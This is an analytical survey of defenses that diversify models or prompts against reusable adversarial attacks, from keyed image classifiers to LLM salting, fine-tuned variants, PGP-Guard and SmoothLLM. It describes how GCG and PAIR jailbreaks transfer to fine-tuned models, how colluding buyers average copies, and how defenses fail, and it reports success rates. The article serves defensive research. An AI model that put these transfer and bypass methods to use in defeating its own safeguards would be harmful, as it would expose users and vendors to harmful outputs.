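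1. Put a small trainable network, h, in place of the secret transformation, and freeze the classifier, f.
2. Train h on ordinary labeled images until the frozen classifier labels them correctly, by minimizing the average loss L(f(h(x)), y).
3. Attack the combination f(h(x)), whose gradients are easy to compute, and submit the resulting images to the real product.

Rusu and colleagues report that this attack reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by block-wise shuffling from 96.98 percent to 0. It probably works because a classifier trained on shuffled images can only reliably classify images shuffled the same way, so its weights contain indirect information about the key. The attack may work less well against the encrypting version of the defense.

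Before this attack, the number of possible keys had looked like strong protection. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number as n!, where n is the number of values in a block. For 48 values, there are about 10⁶¹ orders, far too many to search. But an attacker who wants to fool a classifier doesn't have to find the key. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier under a share q of all keys. The chance that it works on a customer with a randomly chosen key is then

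P = q,

whether there are a thousand keys or 10⁶¹. For a password, a guess is right for one value out of N, so q is 1/N and a larger N makes the attacker's task harder. For a classifier, q depends on how much the variants have in common.

Some changes to an image are the same under all 10⁶¹ shuffling keys. If an attacker brightens all 48 values in a block by the same amount, shuffling those values doesn't affect the change. The attacker can choose a separate amount for each of the 64 blocks in a CIFAR-10 image, though such coarse changes may not be enough to fool a classifier.

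### A key that nobody could guess

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defense, called LINAC, and tried to break it. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to predict a pixel's color from its position. The classifier receives the activations from the middle of this network instead of the image. The key is a 64-bit number that determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it is trained on the pixels.

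The defended classifier was 93.08 percent accurate with the right key. When the researchers tried 100,000 random keys, accuracy averaged about 30 percent and never exceeded 57 percent, so guessing did not produce a usable substitute. They then tried several ways of making adversarial images without the key. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under changes of up to 8 brightness levels. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under all four attack methods.

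| Where the attacker made the images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier | 81.9% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with other keys | 75.6% |
| Ten classifiers with a simplified LINAC that is easier to attack | 51.2% |
| One adversarially trained classifier | 39.2% |
| All 23 surrogate models, including a second adversarially trained one | 37.0% |
| A bypass trained on the target's weights | 35.3% |

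The second row measures reuse between customers with different keys, and by that measure LINAC appears to work somewhat like a salt. But the attacker got much better images from a single adversarially trained classifier that used neither LINAC nor its keys. Since these images don't depend on a key, they would probably work on other customers' variants too, although Rusu and colleagues attacked only one. A vendor that tested transfer only between its own variants would have missed this attack.

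LINAC still resisted the bypass far better than shuffling did, but the researchers don't claim it is robust. It also takes as much computation as running a very large classifier. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) accepts that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defense. It proposes using several secret versions of the step that turns small squares of an image into lists of numbers, and reports good results against attacks. Outside researchers need to scrutinize those results as they did shuffling.

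Each new key also requires more training. AprilPyone and Kiya say that a vendor can replace a leaked key by retraining the model. Giving each customer a different key would also require retraining, so a vendor with a thousand customers would have to train a thousand classifiers.

### A different copy for every buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, looked for a way to make many different copies of a model without retraining. Their attacker is a buyer who wants to fool another buyer's copy. For example, someone might test altered road signs on their own car thousands of times and then put one up where another car will pass it once. The attacker sees only the label their own copy gives each image, and has at most a few attempts against the other buyer's copy.

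The seller adds a small component to each copy of one original classifier. The copy adds the component's scores to the classifier's scores and picks the label with the highest total. The best of the three components in the study compares the image with a set of random patterns that is different for each buyer. Small changes to the image make this component's scores rise and fall steeply, at spots the researchers call attractors. An attacker who looks for the easiest way to change the label therefore tends to exploit the component instead of the classifier.

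The following example uses invented scores for "dog" and "cat".

| Photo of a dog | Original classifier | Total on the attacker's copy | Total on the victim's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.95 / 0.05 | 1.45 / 0.45 | 1.35 / 0.55 |
| Altered by the attacker | 0.90 / 0.10 | 1.00 / 1.05 | 1.35 / 0.50 |

The attacker's changes lower the original classifier's "dog" score by only 0.05. They lower the "dog" score from the attacker's component by 0.40 and raise its "cat" score by 0.55, which is enough to change the label. The victim's component responds to different patterns, so the victim's copy still labels the image "dog".

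Zhang and colleagues tested the copies with three attacks that need only labels. The table shows transfer rates as a share of the images that fooled the attacker's copy.

| How the copies differ | CIFAR-10, three attacks | Road signs, three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained with a different random seed | 5.5%, 5.8%, 27.0% | 5.4%, 7.0%, 7.8% |
| Same classifier, different attractors | 3.7%, 2.5%, 9.2% | 0.7%, 0.5%, 8.4% |
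| Retrained and given different attractors | 3.7%, 2.5%, 5.3% | 0.7%, 0.1%, 2.3% |

The attractors beat retraining in five of the six tests. A retrained copy took more than an hour of training on one GPU and about 78 megabytes of storage, while a set of attractors needed two kilobytes and no training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 96.3 to 94.5 percent for CIFAR-10 and from 95.8 to 95.3 percent for road signs.

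Another design replaces the random patterns with a random pairing of labels. In each copy, part of one label's score counts toward another label, and the pairing differs between buyers. This adds almost no overhead, but without retraining, 20.5 to 34.0 percent of the CIFAR-10 images transferred. In two of the three tests, that was much worse than using a new random seed.

As with fMTD, the rates for retrained copies are probably low in large part because the three attacks used in the test look for the smallest change that works. All the copies with attractors also contain the same original classifier, so an attacker who pushes an image well past that classifier's boundary should be able to fool many buyers' copies with it. The three attacks don't push images that far.

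### Buyers who pool their copies

An attacker can get several copies by buying the product under different names or cooperating with other buyers. Zhang and colleagues tested this by averaging the outputs of the attackers' copies and attacking the average. They assumed the attackers had reconstructed the copies' weights, and kept only the images that fooled every copy the attackers held.

Averaging works because the copies share a classifier but have different components. If M(x) is the original classifier's output and Rₖ(x) the output of component k, the average over n copies, before rescaling, is

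M(x) + (1/n)(R₁(x) + … + Rₙ(x)).

As attackers average over more copies, the first term stays the same, while the variation in the second averages out as it does in EOT. If the components vary independently, that variation is a quarter as large with 16 copies as with one. The average therefore gets closer to the original classifier, whose weaknesses every buyer shares.

The attack's success rate on a new victim rose roughly linearly with the number of copies. Zhang and colleagues considered the rise slow enough for the defense to remain useful. But an attacker who buys the copies once can use the results against every other customer, and a salt would prevent that reuse.

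Zhang, Fang and Chang tried to stop the rise in *Adaptive Attractors* (2023). They found that successful attacks usually changed either the original classifier's scores or the component's scores, and seldom changed both by similar amounts. Attacks mostly exploited the original classifier when the image was close to its decision boundary. Their design therefore varies the component's weight. The weight is high when the classifier's top two labels have similar scores and low when the scores are moderately far apart. It is high again when the top label is far ahead, because even a strong component can't then change the answer for an honest user.

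With this change, the 2021 collusion attack succeeded about 15 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, even with 40 copies. A second collusion attack, which uses only labels, also did worse than before. But that attack couldn't handle more than ten copies, so the researchers could not tell whether its success rate would level off or keep rising.

The 15 percent figure may be too favorable. The designers wanted the changing weight to make an attack go in circles without reaching the decision boundary, and it made the copies harder to attack even for their own buyers. One standard attack fooled the attacker's own copy 97.5 percent of the time with the old attractors and 44.3 percent with the new ones. Adversarial examples may still exist that the attack fails to find, so a fairer test would replace the changing component with something smoother, as Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues did with CrossMax.

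### Tracing an attack to its source

If each copy of a model steers attackers toward different changes to an image, an adversarial image might reveal which copy the attacker used to make it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggested this as a deterrent but did not test it. *Adaptive Attractors* mentions a later framework by Fang and colleagues that gives each copy distinctive properties for this purpose.

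Collusion is also a problem for tracing, and recent studies of fingerprinting have examined it in detail. A fingerprint is a hidden behavior or property that identifies a leaked copy of a model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a model's owner gives each company that hosts it a copy with a different set of fingerprints. Several hosts might pool their copies and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, which would hide any fingerprint that only some of the copies contain.

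The proposed remedy is for the owner to give each fingerprint to each copy with probability p. Three colluders will then have some fingerprints in common, and they can't hide those by comparing answers. With p = 0.243, the scheme identified colluding groups of three almost perfectly once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy.

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers users who average the weights of their copies, which can produce a model whose fingerprint matches none of theirs. Its defense is meant to make such merged models useless. Neither study tests adversarial inputs. This defense also would not stop the collusion attack on classifiers, because those attackers can average their copies' outputs without merging the weights.

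### Models trained not to share adversarial examples

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, train a small set of models together, without a common original model, so that attacks on one fail on the others. They call these models adversarially disjoint. The vendor gives each customer one model from the set at random.

Earlier methods such as GAL only made the models' gradients point in different directions. Abdelnabi and Fritz also penalize transfer directly. During training, they change each image along the gradient of model j and measure how much this raises the loss of model i:

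max( Lᵢ(x + ε·gⱼ) − Lᵢ(x), 0 ).

Training reduces the sum of this quantity over all pairs of models. The transfer penalty accounted for most of the improvement. In a test with three models, average accuracy on adversarial images crafted on another model was 21 percent with gradient separation alone, 85.9 percent with the transfer penalty alone, and 96.2 percent with both.

The researchers trained sets of three to eight models on CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary photos. The table shows the results of a 20-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels.

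| Models in the set | Accuracy of the other models | Average accuracy, including the attacked model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.8% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 93.8% | 75.1% |
| 8 | 89.9% | 78.7% |

The attacked model is wrong nearly every time, so the last column is roughly (n − 1)/n times the middle one. With eight models, an image made on one purchased copy would fool about 21 percent of customers on average, and more than half of those run the same model as the attacker. Eight values would be far too few for a salt. Other attacks transferred more often. One that makes the classifier very confident in the wrong label left the other seven models with an average accuracy of 79.1 percent.

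Larger sets of models are difficult to train. When the researchers penalized every pair in a set of five at each step, accuracy fell on both ordinary and attacked images, so for sets of five or more they used three randomly chosen models at a time. Adding a fifth model to four finished ones also gave worse results than training all five together, so a vendor can't easily produce a new variant for each new customer.

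Holding several models doesn't help the attacker against the rest of the set. In a set of four, adversarial images made on three models together left the fourth with 96.9 percent accuracy. But images made on all four reduced every model's accuracy to 0.1 percent or less. If a vendor distributes eight models at random, an attacker needs about 22 purchases on average to collect them all.

It is also unclear how well the models resist images made outside the set. Their accuracy on one another's adversarial images was often higher than their accuracy on ordinary photos, which was about 94 percent. The attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, and the models may have learned during training to use the resulting patterns as clues to that label. Images made on an unrelated model might not contain the same clues. Abdelnabi and Fritz assume that the attacker doesn't have the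 training data, but they made the images in these tests on models from the set. The LINAC experiments suggest also testing images made on an adversarially trained surrogate.

### What one leaked copy reveals

| Scheme | What must stay secret | What an attacker learns from one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Address-space randomization | The offsets on each machine | One address gives away a whole region of memory, but only on that machine |
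| Keyed classifier | The key and, for shuffling, the weights too | With the weights, a way to attack every customer who has the same classifier and key |
| Copies with attractors | Each copy's weights and the random seed for its component | The original classifier, which is part of every copy |
| Disjoint models | The weights of the other models in the set | How to fool the customers who have the same model |

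Address-space randomization comes closest to a salt because two machines' offsets are unrelated. Among the classifiers, the disjoint models best limit the damage from a leak, but the set is small enough for an attacker to collect. A leaked copy with attractors could do the most damage, because someone who can read its code could remove the added component and attack the original classifier without colluders.

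Zhang, Xu and colleagues expect the seller to prevent this by running the model on a server or inside tamper-resistant hardware. A server also lets the seller limit queries, though the researchers assume a buyer can make about a million. Ordinary software gives much less protection, as the Cylance bypass showed.

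## Does retraining a language model for each deployment stop reusable jailbreaks?

Most companies that build products on language models start with a published base model instead of training their own from scratch. They either use it unchanged or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the work it will do. Two companies that fine-tune the same base model end up with different weights, but neither chose the differences to stop jailbreaks.

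Researchers at the security company Sophos designed a form of fine-tuning, called LLM salting, to stop reusable jailbreaks. In *Locking it down*, Vörös compares a jailbreak that works on every product built on one model to a rainbow table. Salting is meant to make the jailbreak useless by changing how the model internally represents refusal.

### Finding the refusal direction

Salting targets the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in models' activations. Each layer of a language model has a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In LLaMA-2-7B, one of the models Vörös tested, each list has 4,096 numbers.

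Researchers estimate the direction by comparing averages. In the definition that *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses, the direction at a given layer and token position is

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts).

Suppose the list had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones produce (−2, 2) and (0, 2). The averages are (5, 2) and (−1, 2), so r, the difference between them, is (6, 0). The second number varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both groups, so it cancels. The harmful prompts have cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.89 with r, and the harmless ones have −0.71 and 0.

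Real estimates need more prompts. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 of each kind and scales the difference to length 1. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each combination of layer and position gives a different candidate for r. Vörös tested the candidates on separate prompts, following Arditi and colleagues, and kept the one that controlled refusals best, which he calls r*.

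Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds a second direction that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. At the best layers, adding this harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94 percent of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The two directions had opposite effects in one specially designed task.

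### Training a model to refuse differently

Salting continues the model's training with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary training loss + penalty for alignment with r* on harmful prompts.

The ordinary loss trains the model to produce the right words, including refusals of harmful requests. The penalty rises with the cosine similarity between the model's activations and r*. Vörös applies it only at layers 16 to 20, where refusals align most closely with r*. To keep both terms low, the model has to refuse harmful requests using a different internal signal for refusal. Ordinary helpful conversations make up 90% of the training examples, and the rest come from AdvBench.

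Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, without the penalty, barely changes the signal. The activations at layer 16 stayed closely aligned with r* throughout training. A jailbreak that works by suppressing this signal in the base model should therefore often work after ordinary fine-tuning too.

### The test with precomputed prompts

Vörös collected 300 prompts that had jailbroken the original LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and 300 that had jailbroken the original Vicuna-7B, all generated by GCG, the attack that optimizes a suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning or a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) cut the success rate from 100 percent to roughly 40 to 60 percent. Salting cut it to 2.75 percent, or about eight prompts. On Vicuna, salting cut the success rate to 1.35 percent, or about four prompts.

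Salting did not measurably change the models' general ability. Without salting, LLaMA-2-7B scores 46.8 percent and Vicuna 49.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The salted versions' scores differed from these by less than the usual variation between runs. But MMLU doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests, so a salted model could keep its score and still start refusing them.

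The harmful requests in the test also came from AdvBench, and Vörös does not say whether he kept them separate from the training examples. Any overlap would make all the fine-tuned models look safer, but it would not easily explain the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and salting, because both used the same data.

Vörös suggests that this result occurs because salting effectively reverses the refusal direction. A GCG suffix pushes the activations away from r*, which suppresses refusal in the original model but would encourage it in the salted one. This explanation is plausible, but he describes the measurements inconsistently. He writes in the text that GCG makes the activations on harmful prompts look more like those on harmless prompts, but in the caption of one graph he writes that they converge on the activations for harmful prompts in the deeper layers.

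### Where is the salt?

The loss that Vörös describes is the same for every deployment. The direction r* comes from the base model and two sets of prompts, the penalty applies to the same five layers, and the training data are public. Two customers who follow the procedure would therefore push the same model away from the same direction, and their copies would differ only through the random choices in training. Gupta and colleagues found that such differences did little to stop adversarial inputs from transferring between image classifiers.

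If salting does reverse r*, the problem is worse. A direction has only one opposite, so every salted copy would move toward the same place. In the password example, this would be like giving Ann, Ben and Cy the same salt. The attacker's old table would stop working, but one new table would be enough for all three accounts. An attacker could download the base model, salt a copy and run GCG on that copy.

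Sophos' research preview *Getting salty with LLMs* (2025) claims that attackers would have to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. The published experiment doesn't test this, because it only transfers prompts from an unsalted model to a salted one. A direct test would salt two copies of the same model separately, make jailbreaks on one and try them on the other.

Vörös also doesn't report any attacks remade to target a salted model, so it is unknown whether salting makes a model harder to jailbreak or only invalidates old prompts. He leaves larger models and other types of jailbreak to future work. Salting may not stop jailbreaks that make a harmful request look harmless, since they may act on the separate harmfulness direction, which salting doesn't target. Both test models date from 2023, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, so the two results are less independent than they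 appear.

A vendor could add a real salt by drawing a random direction for each customer and training that customer's model to signal refusals along it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes a related defense against abliteration, which removes a model's refusals by editing its weights so that no layer can write along the refusal direction. The defense hides this direction by replacing the activations that trigger refusal with random aliases, then adjusts the layers that read them so that the model refuses as before. The aliases could differ between customers, but if the model's responses stay the same, a prompt that jailbroke the original will also jailbreak the altered copy.

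No full paper, code or independent replication of LLM salting appears to be public as of October 2026. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists the work in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS). But CAMLIS accepted talks based on either a full paper or an extended abstract, so the LLM salting talk may have been based on only an abstract.

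### Jailbreaks made on the base model

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how well ordinary fine-tuning stops jailbreaks from being reused. They made 40 variants by fine-tuning each of eight base models separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of math problems. Their attacker has the base model's weights but never sees the variant or its answers. The attacker must know which base model the variant came from, but some companies announce this, and Tan and colleagues cite methods that identify the base from a product's answers with over 90 percent accuracy.

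They used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had a language model judge the answers. A prompt counts as transferred if it succeeds on both the base and the variant. The transfer rate is the share of all prompts tried that transferred, averaged over the five variants, whereas Vörös started only with prompts that had worked on the base. The fourth column shows each GCG transfer rate divided by GCG's success rate on the base, which makes it comparable with Vörös's figures.

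| Base model | GCG success on the base | GCG transfer to variants | Share of working GCG prompts that transferred | Transfer of prompts built to transfer | The same, with a secret key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 24.4% | 54% | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 9.4% | 39% | 62.6% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 12.4% | 36% | 75.8% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43% | 17.2% | 40% | 89.0% | 31.2% |
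| Qwen 7B | 48% | 17.8% | 37% | 71.0% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30.0% | 56% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 64% | 24.4% | 38% | 67.2% | 23.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 72% | 39.6% | 55% | 85.6% | 33.8% |

Vörös found that between 36 and 56 percent of the working GCG prompts survived fine-tuning. The 54 percent here falls within that range, and both teams tested the Llama 2 7B chat model. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that GCG worked equally well on the base model in both underlying experiments. Still, in both studies, ordinary fine-tuning stopped about half of the prompts made with GCG, the standard method.

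Fine-tuning protected much less against prompts that Tan and colleagues had optimized to transfer. These prompts succeeded in 63 to 89 percent of attempts on variants the attacker had never queried. For most base models, they succeeded more often than running GCG directly on the variant's own weights. GCG prompts seem to fail after fine-tuning partly because they fit the base model too closely, much as the early attacks on random resizing fit one network too closely. Vörös tested salting only against GCG prompts, so his low attack success rates may not hold for prompts optimized to transfer.

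The judge's verdicts slightly overstate the harm. Two people read 50 randomly chosen successes against one fine-tuned Llama 2 model and found specific, usable harmful content in 37. In the other 13, the model complied but gave no usable details. At that ratio, the 69.6 percent success rate for Llama 2 7B would mean that about 51 percent of attempts produced something an attacker could use.

Other ways of retraining left many jailbreaks working. Further training on human preferences after fine-tuning left the jailbreak success rate at 54 to 76 percent, depending on the base model. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes through the data had little effect on a Llama 2 variant. Adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered success by 3 to 20 percentage points. Circuit breakers, like salting, change a model's internal representations, and this retraining is meant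 to disrupt harmful answers. It lowered success by 11 to 27 points, but 48 to 67 percent of the prompts still worked.

Starting from a different base model helps somewhat more. Prompts usually transferred best to variants of the base they were made on, but many combinations of unrelated models still had success rates above 60 percent, so an attacker who guesses the wrong base may still succeed. Prompts made on Llama 2 13B were the exception, averaging about 37 percent on variants of other bases. Prompts made on one fine-tuned variant also worked moderately well on other variants of the same base, so a customer could use their own copy as a surrogate for another customer's.

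### A secret key applied before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues also propose a defense, PGP-Guard, in which the company secretly rewrites the base model's weights before fine-tuning it. The rewriting doesn't change any of the model's answers. A random key determines two operations:

- In the blocks that process each token separately, the key shuffles the hidden units. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights into and out of these units and b₁ holds their offsets, the new values are PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ, where P is the shuffle and Pᵀ undoes it.
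- In the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, the key multiplies some weights by random factors and divides the matching weights by the same factors.

The company then fine-tunes the rewritten model as usual. Prompts built to transfer succeeded on the resulting variants 16 to 34 percent of the time (last column of the table), compared with 63 to 89 percent without the defense. Ordinary performance changed little. Accuracy on math problems was 29.3 percent with the defense and 28.3 percent without it, and the share of generated programs with valid syntax fell by about three or four percentage points on two programming datasets.

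Before fine-tuning, every jailbreak for the base model still works on the rewritten model, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning. Shuffling the hidden units should contribute nothing, because training treats them all alike and would produce the same fine-tuned model with its units in a different order.

The random factors can change what the model learns. Suppose a model uses two weights, q and k, only through their product. The model behaves identically with q = k = 1 and with q = 10 and k = 0.1, because the product is 1 in both cases. In plain gradient descent, a small training step changes the product in proportion to q² + k², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same step has about 50 times the effect. Optimizers that even out the step sizes, as is common for language models, would reduce that ratio to about five.

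So the key may protect a variant by making fine-tuning move it further from the base model, or in an unusual direction. But ordinary fine-tuning with other learning rates did not have this effect, so larger steps alone probably don't explain it. Testing each operation separately would help identify the cause, which matters because an attacker who understood it might be able to imitate it without the key.

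Tan and colleagues tried a simpler attack on the key's secrecy. The attacker draws a random key, uses it to rewrite and fine-tune a copy of the base model, and develops jailbreak prompts on that copy. They tried ten keys for each of three base models and reported the highest success rate for each dataset, which ranged from 22 to 38 percent. On average, this was only four or five percentage points higher than using the original base model, and each trial took about 12 GPU-hours.

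This is the closest available test of whether attacks transfer between two customers with different keys. A wrong key, like a wrong salt, is of little use to the attacker. But a fifth to a third of the old attacks still work, which doesn't happen with salted passwords, and an attacker can send more than one. Tan and colleagues concede that someone with the protected model's weights could work out an approximate key. They rule this out by assuming the model runs on a server where nobody else can read its weights.

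### The cost of serving many variants

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model in about 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about six GPU-hours. At that rate, fine-tuning a separate variant for each of a thousand customers would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. Models with 13 billion parameters took at least twice as long.

Running the variants may cost more than training them. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so a thousand variants need 14 terabytes. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most five variants, with little room left to process requests. A shared model can answer many customers' requests in one batch, so the GPU reads the weights from memory once for the whole batch. Separate models lose this saving, and a customer who sends few requests leaves expensive hardware idle.

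Small adapters avoid much of this cost. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the base weights stay fixed and training produces only a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, the variant uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in W. If the same ratio held throughout the model, each customer's adapter would take about 55 megabytes. A thousand adapters and one shared base would then need about 70 gigabytes instead of 14 terabytes, although the server would have to do some extra computation for each adapter.

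An ordinary LoRA adapter offers no more protection than full fine-tuning. When both kinds of variant were trained on the same general instructions, prompts built to transfer succeeded on 66 to 85 percent of attempts against LoRA variants and 62 to 83 percent against fully fine-tuned ones. Against LoRA variants of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, they succeeded on 52 to 64 percent.

An adapter would have to contain a deliberate difference, and nobody has published a test of salting or PGP-Guard in an adapter. It should be possible in principle, since circuit breakers already use LoRA to change a model's representations. With PGP-Guard, a company could train the adapter on the rewritten base and then reverse the shuffling and scaling, so that the adapter fits the original base and produces the same answers. All customers could then share one copy of the base, but the defense might not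 work as well when fine-tuning can make only small corrections.

Adapters don't reduce the work of checking each variant. A safety test on one customer's model doesn't show that the next customer's model refuses reliably, especially if the vendor has deliberately changed how each one refuses. Updates are also harder, because a vendor that replaces a shared base model may have to retrain and retest a thousand adapters, whereas BlackBerry could send one repaired model to every Cylance customer.

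## Does randomizing the prompt stop reusable jailbreaks?

Changing the text that reaches the model is much cheaper than retraining and testing a separate model for each customer, and a company can do it even with a rented model that it can't retrain. Some defenses randomly alter or reword each incoming prompt, so that a jailbreak prepared in advance may stop working. Others vary the application's own instructions, so that an attacker can't tailor text to them.

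### SmoothLLM: a vote over noisy copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing from images to text. Their defense handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. Change a small percentage of the characters in each copy at random, by inserting extra characters, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
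3. Send every copy to the model and judge automatically whether each response complies with a harmful request.
4. Return a randomly chosen response from the majority. A tie counts as safe.

With ten copies, an attack has to work on at least six. If it works on each copy with probability p, it wins the vote with probability

C(10,6) p⁶(1 − p)⁴ + C(10,7) p⁷(1 − p)³ + … + p¹⁰,

where C(10,6) is the number of ways to choose six copies out of ten.

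| Chance that the attack works on one copy | Chance that it wins the vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

Voting helps only against prompts that most random changes break. A jailbreak that survives 70 percent of the changes succeeds more often after the vote than on a single noisy copy. Unlike the members of an ensemble, the copies succeed or fail independently, because the defense draws new noise for each one.

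Because the noise changes with each submission, a prompt that fails once may also succeed when resubmitted. A prompt with a 5 percent chance of winning the vote has about a 64 percent chance of winning at least once in 20 submissions.

### Why noise stops optimized suffixes

GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish that works only as an exact string. In tests by Robey and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 98 percent of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. SmoothLLM, which randomly replaces characters in copies of the prompt, cut both rates below 1 percent when it used more than six copies.

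SmoothLLM also stopped nearly all suffixes reused on other models. Suffixes made on Vicuna worked 28.7 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 24.9 percent on Google's PaLM 2, but less than 1 percent of the time on either model with SmoothLLM. These results are for the best settings found for each model, so a company that had to choose its settings in advance might do slightly worse.

The defense has a mathematical guarantee for "k-unstable" suffixes, which fail exactly when at least k of their characters change. If the defense replaces 5 percent of the characters (eight) in a 168-character prompt with a 96-character suffix, about the average for Llama 2, the published formula gives the following values for ten copies.

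| Changes needed to break the suffix (k) | Chance that one copy stops the attack | Chance that the vote stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 1% | Nearly 0% |

The smoothing guarantee for images depends on how the model classifies noisy copies, which the defender can measure, while SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on k, a property of the attacker's prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes SmoothLLM's assumption by allowing the attack to succeed on a small share ε of heavily altered copies. With k = 2 and ε = 10 percent, one copy would stop the attack at least 89 percent of the time. But the defender still has to assume that the attacker will use a fragile suffix.

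### Why noise does not stop jailbreaks in plain language

Many jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play scenario that gives the model a reason to comply. A few typos don't change what the scenario means. The model has to interpret honest users' prompts correctly despite the same typos, so it will usually interpret the attacker's prompt correctly too.

Robey and colleagues tested this with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a request in natural language. They also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The table shows attack success rates averaged over Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

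| Attack | No defense | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24% | 0.5% | 0.75% |
| PAIR | 53% | 36% | 21% |

The filter stopped GCG equally well without any randomness. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, but PAIR still succeeded 47 percent of the time on Vicuna and 25 percent on GPT-4.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that alter or check prompts, found no benefit from SmoothLLM against jailbreaks that rely on meaning. These jailbreaks succeeded 13.33 percent of the time without a defense and 15.17 percent with SmoothLLM. In two of six comparisons, on DeepSeek and Phi-4 models, SmoothLLM raised the success rate by up to 14 percentage points. The audit concludes that SmoothLLM's noise leaves such attacks intact, so its vote reproduces the model's own tendency to comply or refuse.

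Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on SmoothLLM. GCG can't directly average its gradients over SmoothLLM's altered copies of a prompt, the way EOT does for images, because changing characters can change the number of tokens. So they attacked a substitute that adds noise to the tokens, then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defense. These worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes. But this tests only the kind of attack that SmoothLLM handles best. An attacker who can query the defended system could keep rewriting a plain-language prompt until it works despite the noise.

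### What SmoothLLM costs honest users

The defense queries the model once per copy, so ten copies take ten queries. Robey and colleagues also measured accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. With 20 copies and 5 percent of the characters overwritten in one stretch, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 70.3 percent for Llama 2 and from 77.4 to 71.9 percent for Vicuna. Replacing scattered characters lowered accuracy more, to 62.1 percent for Llama 2 with ten copies.

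The researchers suggest a variant that avoids most of this loss, in which the model answers the original prompt if the vote finds it safe. They report that the variant stops attacks about as well as the standard version. This is puzzling, because if every noisy copy of a GCG prompt failed to jailbreak the model, the vote would find the prompt safe and the model would then answer the original jailbreak. The published description probably leaves out a step.

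### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Another way to disrupt a jailbreak that depends on an exact string is to have a second language model rewrite the prompt. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, with a setting that lets its wording vary between runs.

They also tested retokenization, which leaves the text unchanged but splits it into tokens differently. A model that normally receives "studying" as one token might instead receive "study" and "ing". The defense randomly skips some of the merges that build longer tokens from shorter ones. This could disrupt an optimized suffix if it depends on a particular sequence of tokens, while ordinary words should keep their meaning.

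The table shows attack success rates for GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco. Retokenization skipped 40 percent of the merges.

| Model | Harmful request alone | With suffix | Suffix and paraphrasing | Suffix and retokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% |
| Falcon 7B | 78% | 70% | Not tested | 78% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | Not tested |

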